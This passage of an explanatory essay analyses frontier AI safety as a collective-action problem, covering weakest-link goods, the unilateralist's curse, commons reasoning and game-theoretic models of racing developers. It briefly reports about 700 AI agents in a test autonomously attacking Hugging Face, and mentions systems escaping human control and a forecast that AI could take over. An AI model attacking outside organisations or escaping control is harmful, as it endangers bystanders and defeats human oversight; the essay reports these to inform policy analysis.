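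However, a discovery protects nobody from a developer that doesn't use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Wider adoption would have done more to prevent those incidents than better research, and adoption depends on every developer. Publishing safety research also has drawbacks. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes systems easier to oversee may also make them more powerful. Developers can share incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms without losing much competitive advantage, but they have more reason to withhold alignment techniques that also improve performance.

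Safeguards against misuse are much closer to a weakest-link good. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can try each available model in turn, and four refusals achieve little if the fifth model provides it. The weakest safeguards matter most because the attacker can choose which model to use. Loss of control is different because nobody seeks out the least careful developer. Each developer adds its own chance of an accident, as in the calculation with independent risks, and careless developers add more.

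An accident can also harm people unconnected to the developer. In July 2026, AI agents in a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), about 700 agents joined the attack, and it was the first publicly documented case of AI systems autonomously attacking an organisation outside the experiment. Other developers could not have protected Hugging Face by securing their own tests.

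For the security of model weights, the answer depends on how many developers have similar models. If five companies hold equally capable models, a thief will target the company with the worst security, so security is a weakest-link good. If one company is well ahead, only its own security protects the most capable model. Varian's analysis of attackers offers some hope in either case, because the attacker gives up when defence costs little enough relative to what the defender would lose. The defender then needs only enough protection to keep the attacker from trying again. Otherwise the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps trying. None of this applies to open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

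The fastest developer sets the pace of the frontier. If four developers advance by 1 unit a year and a fifth advances by 2, the frontier advances by 2, even if the other four slow down. If only the fifth slows down, the frontier still advances by 1. This is the free driver's formula again, with speed in place of cooling, and Barrett classed this kind of problem as mutual restraint. But the fastest developer could also be the most careful, in which case the pace would depend on one company and the safeguards on another.

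Far fewer actors could be the free driver in frontier AI than in geoengineering, because reaching the frontier costs far more than $8 billion a year of spraying once chips and data centres are included. However, AI has no counterpart to Lehmann's counter-geoengineering. Rivals can try to deny a developer chips or staff, but they can't undo what it has already built.

### When everyone means well

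A single actor can also cause trouble when, unlike a free driver, they want the same thing as the rest of the group. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of people who all care about the common good and could each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the group takes the step too often, because one person who is too optimistic can take it alone.

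Suppose releasing a certain model's weights would be harmful, and each of five developers able to release them has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases the weights is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty developers, it would be 88%. If the five decided by majority vote, the chance of a harmful release would be below 1%. In practice the errors would overlap, since developers read the same research and run similar tests. This would lower the 41% figure and probably raise the majority-vote figure.

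The published version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes that people in this position should be more reluctant to act alone. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that history doesn't clearly support the principle. Lone actors have sometimes been right when the majority was wrong. The problem is reversed if every member can veto a step, because one excessive pessimist can then block something useful.

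The unilateralist's curse is most relevant to AI when a decision is irreversible. A developer can withdraw a product it released too early, but it can't take back published weights. Before publishing weights, it therefore has more reason to ask what its competitors concluded about similar models and why they held back.

### How much harm can a careless laggard do?

In the example so far, the careless developer has been as capable as the others. If it is well behind the frontier, the label "weakest link" can be misleading. Suppose a catastrophe caused by one of the four careful developers would do 100 units of damage, but one caused by the fifth developer's weaker models could do only 10. The four together then account for 4 units of expected damage (four times 1% of 100), and the careless developer accounts for 1 unit (10% of 10). The priority is now to make the leaders safer, even though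 each is already only a tenth as likely to cause a catastrophe.

This comfort may not last long, since followers reach the leaders' current capabilities within months. When the careless developer's models can also do 100 units of damage, the expected damage from them rises to 10 units. The outcome depends on how well the rest of the world uses the time before then. For example, the leaders' models might find and fix software vulnerabilities before the careless developer's models can exploit them, or help develop treatments for an engineered disease.

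Strong defences can make up for a weak link. If outside defences stopped four out of five catastrophes, whichever developer caused them, the 13.5% risk in the original example would fall to 2.8%, a bigger improvement than making the careless developer as careful as the rest. Barrett thought countries were likely to take this approach to bioterrorism, spending less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines, because a country can't rely on every other country to prevent an attack.

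But defences also have weak links. A security fix protects only the users who install it, and the open-weight model that turned Firefox's fixes into attacks exploited the delay before users updated. Defences also seem least reliable against a system that has escaped human control and can look for ways around them. AI safety is therefore most like a weakest-link problem when the careless actor is close to the frontier and the damage is hard to limit afterwards.

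The right remedy also depends on why the laggard is careless. Many of the countries that still had smallpox wanted to eliminate it but lacked the means, so money and expertise solved the problem. Some AI developers may be in the same position, and sharing tests and monitoring tools would help them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds for poorer countries, citing the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing countries. Such funds could help governments that can't afford to monitor AI but would do little about a wealthy company that skips safety work to save time.

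A developer like that needs a different incentive. Varian found that making one party pay for every failure doesn't generally work with weakest-link goods. A court or regulator has to set a standard of care and make whoever falls below it pay. If the standard is right, each party's best choice is to meet it as long as the others do. AI developers also have less reason to help a careless rival than rich countries had to help poor ones fight smallpox, because a safer competitor may be a more successful one.

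## Is frontier AI a tragedy of the commons?

The main reason to call frontier AI a tragedy of the commons is that a developer, like a herdsman adding a cow to a shared pasture, keeps the gains and bears only a small part of the damage. Unlike a single cow on a pasture, though, a single AI system might cause a catastrophe, and its developer would be among the victims.

### What a developer stands to gain and lose

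Suppose a company worth $500 billion is deciding whether to release a more capable model. The release would add $20 billion to the company's value, and customers would gain another $100 billion beyond what they pay. It would also carry a 1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $100 trillion of damage worldwide, somewhat less than annual world output.

| | The company | The world, including the company |
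|---|---|---|
| Gain from release | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| Loss if disaster happens | $500 billion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss at 1% | $5 billion | $1 trillion |
| Gain minus expected loss | +$15 billion | −$880 billion |
| Highest risk worth taking | about 4% | about 0.12% |

The company bears 0.5% of the expected damage. At any risk between 0.12% and 4%, it would profit from a release that leaves the world worse off on average. If part of the $20 billion came from customers who switched from a rival, the world's gain would be smaller.

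The company's staff would also be in danger, and they presumably care about that, which makes the company more careful but not nearly careful enough. If the disaster would kill everyone on Earth, and each of 10,000 employees values their own life and those of three relatives at $10 million each, the private loss grows by $400 billion, or $4 billion at a 1% risk. The company's expected loss rises to $9 billion, which is still less than its gain. Valuing everyone else's life at the same $10 million brings the world's expected loss to about $820 trillion.

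### A model of voluntary restraint

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, applied commons reasoning to a more modest kind of restraint, asking when AI researchers would follow ethics guidelines that nobody enforces. An earlier survey had found 84 documents setting out such guidelines, but there was little sign that they changed what researchers did.

In the model, 100 researchers work in groups of up to 20, such as laboratories. Each researcher starts with one unit and can give up some of it to follow the guidelines. If too few members of a group do so, everyone in the group risks losing part of what they have; otherwise, nobody loses anything more. Researchers then tend to copy others who have done better.

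Suppose that each member loses 0.1 by following the guidelines and 0.5 on average if the group fails, and that half the group must comply for it to succeed. Each of the other members has a 50% chance of complying. In a group of four, one researcher's choice decides the outcome only if exactly one of the other three complies, which has a 37.5% chance. Complying therefore has an expected benefit of 0.19, more than the 0.1 loss. In a group of 20, exactly nine of the other 19 would have to comply, which has a 17.6% chance. The expected benefit falls to 0.09, less than the loss from complying.

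In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, cooperation also did best in small groups where complying required little sacrifice and people thought failure was likely and would have serious consequences. LaCroix and Mohseni recommended aiming agreements at individual laboratories or professional bodies, making participation voluntary, and limiting the number of demands in each document.

However, in this model, a group that ignores the guidelines harms only itself. Small groups do so well partly because their members suffer the consequences of their own choices. A disaster at a frontier developer could harm everyone, so the relevant group would be at least the whole industry. Agreements within each laboratory would not remove the temptation to impose risks on outsiders.

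### Why the label may not fit

The most obvious objection is that no company profits from a catastrophe caused by its own system, so even a selfish company has reason to stop if the danger is high enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about their own profits and choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

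Fudenberg and Koh compared two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. If the risk is low, only racing is stable, while at intermediate levels either can be. If the risk is high, only pacing is stable, so even firms that care only about profit will hold back. But the firms judge the risk against their own profits, so a 1% risk can look small to a company that stands to lose $500 billion, even when the world stands to lose $100 trillion.

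A second objection is that frontier AI doesn't use up a shared resource, since one developer's model doesn't leave less intelligence for the next developer to build. Chips and electricity are scarce, but they have owners who charge for them. One could treat the amount of risk the world will tolerate as the shared resource. If people would accept at most a 1% chance of catastrophe per decade, three developers that each add 0.5% would exceed the limit. In a fishery, though, each trip brings in less as fish become scarce, which eventually discourages boats from going out. *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that AI has no such brake. This difference makes "commons" a poor description of frontier AI, but it is no reason to worry less about overuse.

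AI also brings large public benefits, whereas Hardin's extra cows benefited only their owner. If the model in the example helped researchers find treatments worth $2 trillion to the public, the benefit would exceed the expected loss of $1 trillion. The developer might be too slow to release it, since most of the benefit would go to others. But the alternative to releasing a model now is usually to release a safer version later. If waiting a year would cost the public $100 billion and halve the risk, it would save $500 billion in expected damage, so waiting would be better.

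### The game depends on what developers believe

Whether two developers face a prisoner's dilemma depends partly on how dangerous they think their work is. In the two-developer game from *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, going ahead brings a gain of 1. The table extends that game by varying how much the risk reduces each developer's payoff when one goes ahead and when both do.

| Cost to each if one goes ahead | Cost to each if both do | Only I go ahead | Neither does | Only my rival does | Both do | Game |
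|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 | Deadlock |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 | Chicken |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.75 | Stag hunt |

A game of Chicken arises when one developer working alone is fairly safe but two competing developers are very dangerous, perhaps because they cut corners to keep up.

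Rivals may also disagree about which game they are playing. Suppose developer A believes the figures in the stag hunt row and developer B believes those in the deadlock row. B will go ahead whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects −1.5 from holding back and −0.75 from joining in, so it joins in, even though it believes both are making a terrible mistake. Offering B a treaty wouldn't help, because B thinks it would lose by signing, but evidence of danger might. LaCroix and Mohseni suggested that overstating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them, but that seems like poor advice when the outcome depends on a sceptical rival trusting the evidence.

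The answer also depends on how far ahead the players look. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each per round, while two who both develop safely get 1 each. A player who is unsafe alone gets 2.4 and leaves the other with 0.6. Each round is therefore a deadlock, but unsafe development also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, both would do better by being safe throughout, even though being unsafe still gives them more in every round.

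In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether racing is in a country's interest. They argue that racing increases the danger to the racer too, that its advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that it makes the rival more likely to race. Supporters of racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about the size of these effects, restraint could be in a country's interest even without an agreement.

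The same developers may also play different games over different decisions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Two companies could easily agree on a safety test and still refuse to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for pacing in September 2026 and that other leaders of American AI companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon voiced support. Developers in a deadlock would have no reason to want a joint slowdown, so these statements are some evidence that the developers see a common interest. The evidence is weak, however, because voicing support is easy and a slowdown that preserved everyone's current position would suit whoever was ahead.

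### When would a country want a moratorium?

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant intellectual work) often argue that each country would gain by continuing to develop it while others stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) challenge this argument in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a model of two rival states.

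Each state either races or pauses. One state eventually wins, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing if W is 1. If the winner loses control of its system, both states suffer a loss of C. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, while a state that wins after pausing has none. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

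Suppose the two states are equally capable, W is 1, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, for an expected value of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins about 82% of the time, for an expected value of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This is less than 0.5 once C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning, exceeds about 1.6. Above that threshold, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses. The paper's formulas give a second threshold of about 8.9, above which a state does better to pause even if its rival races.

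| Cost of losing control (C) | A state's best choice | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Do the same as the rival | Stag hunt |
| Above 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does | None, since both will pause |

Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the technological uncertainty instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because each state is then less sure that it would win by racing.

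Unequal states may choose differently. Suppose one would win 90% of the time if both raced or both paused, and C is 2. The leader should pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win without racing, which would add to the danger. The laggard should race, because otherwise it will almost certainly lose. The leader therefore has no incentive to stop pausing, even though the laggard races.

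So a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if the state fears losing control enough relative to what it hopes to win. Roussel and colleagues accept that the scope for this looks limited now but argue that it is growing. They cite open letters from researchers, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These show rising concern among researchers and the American public, but they are much weaker evidence of how the American and Chinese governments weigh a catastrophe against losing to each other.

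The model may also make pausing look more attractive than it is. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still wins the full prize safely, but a real moratorium could postpone that prize for decades. If the delay cut the value of a joint pause from 0.5 to 0.3 for each state, C would have to reach about 3.2, instead of 1.6, for a state to keep pausing alongside its rival. The model also assumes that there are only two states and that both consider a catastrophe equally bad. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

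### Is climate change a free-rider problem in practice?

Political scientists disagree about whether free-riding explains government policy even on climate change, the textbook case. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2018; final version 2020), Aklin and Mildenberger argued that the evidence for this theory is weak compared with its influence. They reasoned that if governments were mainly worried about free-riders, each would match its policy to what others did, and few would act without a treaty to restrain free-riding. Their review of policy data, archives and interviews supported neither prediction.

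Aklin and Mildenberger thought that conflict within countries over who pays explained climate policy better than free-riding between countries. Coal companies and their workers stand to lose from strict limits, while makers of wind turbines stand to gain. A government that depends on coal-mining regions for votes may reject a carbon tax even if every other country has one.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action make neither prediction, so the test could not count against those models. A country can free-ride and still cut emissions. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, and one country bears a tenth of it. That country will make any cut that costs less than $20 a tonne, with or without a treaty. It free-rides by refusing the cuts that cost between $20 and $200. If each tonne does the same damage, the country's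 limit stays at $20 whatever others do, so it need not match their cuts.

Aklin and Mildenberger stood by their original claim in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Survey evidence on reciprocity gives them some support. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2013), Tingley and Tomz studied public opinion in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for making emissions cuts depend on cuts by others. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran experiments in ten major emitters and found that a foreign government's pledge raised public support for ambitious policy only if the pledge was unconditional.

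Governments also seem to follow one another more than simple free-riding would predict. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries passed more climate laws after other countries did. After Joe Biden won the 2020 American election, the chance that another country would pass a climate law in a given month rose by about seven percentage points, although free-riders should have done less. There was no clear change after Donald Trump's win in 2016. Melnick suggests that governments learn from one another whether green policies are worthwhile. But the 2020 estimate uses about four years of data on either side of the election, so the pandemic and other events could have affected it.

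On the other side, *Collective action in an asymmetric world* found signs of "cheap riding" in countries' pledges before the Paris climate conference, and argued that countries with a small stake have the strongest incentive to do it.

These findings can be reconciled. Free-riding can explain why the world's total effort is too low, while domestic conflict explains which governments act and when. Something similar could be true of AI. An agreement with China would remove one reason for American developers to hurry, but their investors would still want a return and their customers would still want better models.

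### Which AI harms are commons problems?

The commons model fits AI best where many people each do a little damage to something they all rely on. Suppose thousands of sellers use AI to write fake product reviews. Each gains some sales but slightly weakens shoppers' trust in reviews, which all the sellers rely on. Once shoppers stop reading them, the reviews are useless to everyone, including the sellers who faked them. Similarly, volunteers who maintain free software could run out of time if thousands of people sent them AI-written bug reports of doubtful value. The number of frontier developers hardly matters here, because the damage comes from users. The natural remedy would be limits or charges on each user, as with fishing quotas.

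A catastrophic error by one developer doesn't fit the tragedy of the commons. The company in the opening example would accept a 1% risk of disaster even if it had no rivals, so an agreement among developers wouldn't address its reason for going ahead. The risk is a simple externality, but making the company pay for the damage afterwards wouldn't be enough, because it has only $500 billion to lose and the damage is 200 times that. Someone would have to check the system before its release and be able to stop the release.

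Racing falls between these cases. A few developers each add to the danger, and each hurries partly because the others do, but they aren't using up a shared resource. If they would all prefer a slower pace, they have a collective-action problem that an agreement might solve, but any developers who think the danger is small may see no reason to sign.

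## What changes when the winner of a race may take most of the gains?

A country that keeps burning coal while others cut back saves money every year, and no single neighbour loses much. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and would cost $50 to avoid, the country saves $50 on each tonne it emits, and a neighbour that bears 2% of the damage loses $4. The neighbour can start free-riding next year on the same terms.

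A developer that speeds up may be trying to win a prize that its rivals then can't have. Suppose two equally matched developers compete for a prize worth $1 trillion. If one can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80% by skipping safety work, its expected winnings rise by $300 billion and its rival's fall by the same amount. The rival therefore has a strong reason to skip safety work too.

A winner-take-all prize goes wholly or mostly to whoever finishes first, so competitors lose more by delaying. A country that starts cutting emissions five years late has added to the warming but can still cut, whereas a developer that pauses for five years may find that a rival has already won.

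### A race between teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster.

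In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers each get 1 − e, where e is what they call enmity. At e = 0.5, the losers get half as much as the winner. At e = 1, they get nothing, so a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. A company that cared only about its own profits would see a pure winner-take-all prize this way, even if it felt no hostility toward its rivals.

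Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, because it gets s from its own AI but only s(1 − e) from a rival's. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by d/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five.

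If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, with a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake it. When μ and e are both 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five, so the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. In the remaining case, where each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three cases, calculated from the formulas.

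| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

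Extra teams usually add to the danger, except in the last two rows, where teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams gamble then, and with five teams it is less likely that all of them are weak. Lower enmity reduces the risk throughout, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could achieve it by sharing discoveries, merging or agreeing on common aims.

Their more surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. This is a poor argument for secrecy, because each team in the model chooses only once and can't react to what the others do. When firms interact repeatedly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

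### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Developers would have some reason to hurry even without a prize, because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan (2026) tried to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of this shared danger in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three developers advance from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. One of them wins a commercial prize, and each month of head start improves a developer's odds. A developer wins a third of the time when all three are level, and 55% of the time when it is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other.

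In the main scenario, the three developers race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of speed, they would take 55 months and the chance would be 12%. The common pace that is best for the three together would take 69 months, with a 6% chance. Removing the contest therefore eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common pace, but this share depends on the order of the calculation. If each developer first had to take into account all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then lower it by only another 27 points.

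These figures describe a scenario, not the real industry. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a race, but it can't show that real developers face a contest that strong. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average, down from 65%.

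The risk can be high even when the winner takes only part of the gains. When Gan reduced the prize from half of the industry's final value to a quarter, the risk fell from 75% to 49%, still far above the 6% under the common pace. The risk also rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts more of it from safety to speed. In their model, firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

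Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever builds it. Success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the other firms, and every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe. The winner can expect 50 − 75 = −25, and each loser can expect −75. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the winner. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well compete and hope to win.

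Making the catastrophe worse doesn't change the choice in this example. If each firm lost 1,500 in it, the winner could expect −700 and a loser −750, so winning would still be better by 50. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect on the race, because a loss that falls on every player cancels out when their payoffs are compared.

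This reasoning, like the argument that somebody will build the dangerous system anyway, holds only if one more firm adds no danger. Suppose a firm that was confident of winning could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 45% by withdrawing. If it would lose 150 in a catastrophe, it would still race, because its expected payoff would be −25 from racing and −67.5 from withdrawing. If it would lose 1,500, it would withdraw, because its expected payoff would be −700 from racing and −675 from withdrawing. So whether a leading developer races can depend on how much it believes it adds to the danger.

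### An experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave when there is a prize for finishing first. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved it forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race was expected to last nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, on top of small payments for each round.

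Only the winner faced any risk. A winner who had always been unsafe lost all their earnings from the race with a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. A winner who had been unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Two players who make the same choices tie and get half the prize each, or 50 units. With that half included, each expects 59 units if both are safe, and gets 68 if both are unsafe and avoid a setback. Above a 13% risk of a setback, both would do better by being safe, but each may still be tempted to be unsafe. An unsafe player facing a safe one collects the whole prize and 2.4 units a round, for a total of 121.6 if it avoids a setback, and leaves the other with 5.4. A player therefore expects more from being unsafe until the risk reaches about 51% if its rival is safe, or about 92% if its rival is unsafe.

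For players who never vary their choice, the same race is a deadlock when the risk is below 13%, a prisoner's dilemma between 13% and 51%, and a stag hunt between 51% and 92%. Players who vary their choice can exploit a rival who is always safe, because one unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. In a nine-round race, that round carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the highest-risk group.

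Participants chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be safer than the 60% group and that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group later, and it differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect.

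The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what people did. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead, so players who were behind took more risks. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the pattern did not hold for players who had just been unsafe.

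The experiment also did not test whether people would endanger others, because an unsafe player risked only their own earnings. It does suggest that people copy a competitor's caution as well as its recklessness. Among AI developers, copying caution could help only where rivals can see each other's safety work.

### Does such a prize exist?

The main argument that the winner's gains could last is that AI may speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate that research. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) says Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude model was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. By "leading", Anthropic meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a general instruction,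 though still under human supervision.

In Gan's scenario, better models make research faster, so the second half of the progress takes only about 3 of the 18 months. When the leader finished, a rival four months behind would have made about 41% of the progress, and a rival seven months behind, the average lag of Chinese models, would have made a quarter of it. Either rival would still finish a few months later, so the leader would keep most of the gains only if it could use those months to do something its rivals couldn't reverse.

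Forecasters disagree about how close such acceleration is. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. If they did, no developer would take the gains. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) presents a sceptic's view of self-improving AI.

Military power is the most plausible way to turn a short lead into a permanent one. A state with much better AI might disable a rival's weapons or networks before the rival caught up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a decisive advantage would take a large lead, and that theft and sabotage make such a lead hard to get. A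 rival that expected to lose for good might attack first. The four-year US nuclear monopoly after 1945 did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that a winner would stay ahead permanently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Even so, followers have matched the leaders within months, partly because catching up takes less and less compute.

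Commercial leads look fragile too. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but said the lead could be fleeting, particularly as Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth, whereas a company that had won the market could have raised its prices.

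Customers may stay with a supplier after it loses its technical lead. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that half of a lead on benchmarks disappears in 6 to 12 months but that the cost of switching suppliers lasts. Several companies could therefore hold secure positions without any of them taking the whole market.

On this evidence, AI is not a winner-take-all business today. It could become one if AI research speeds up sharply, and past market shares are little help in predicting that. Developers may also race because they wrongly believe the winner would take most of the gains, since each team's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model depends on how much it thinks it would lose if a rival won. Racing also doesn't require a single winner. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, and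 a company with bills of that size can't easily let competitors take its customers.

The winner would gain less if rivals could copy its advances faster. Gan considers the extreme case where every developer publishes its capability findings at once. No developer can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would choose together. In practice, developers publish late and incompletely, so the leader keeps some of its head start. Publishing all findings at once would also give them to foreign rivals and to people who might misuse them.

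### Can competition make safety cheaper?

In clean energy, competition makes the collective-action problem easier. Solar panels and lithium-ion battery packs cost roughly 90% less than in 2010, largely because manufacturers competed to produce more of them at lower cost. If each doubling of total production cuts the price by 20%, about the historical rate for solar panels, ten doublings reduce it to 11% of its starting level.

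Lower prices reduce the temptation to free-ride, because more emissions cuts become worth making for a country's own benefit. If clean power becomes cheaper than coal, even a country that doesn't care about the climate has a reason to switch. A manufacturer that loses this race may go bankrupt, but cheaper panels remain available, even to countries that make none.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies can compete over safety, in a "Race to the Top". Companies can adopt one another's published safety techniques, and responsible practices help attract staff. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. This is an anecdote from the head of Anthropic, the company that benefits most from the story. He also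 concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up the whole field, and he calls for legislation to limit the pace.

The comparison with solar panels works best for the kinds of safety that customers want anyway. Someone who buys cheap solar power cuts emissions even if they don't care about emissions. Similarly, a business will pay for a coding agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete its files. But it gains much less from months of testing for a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, and that testing delays the product.

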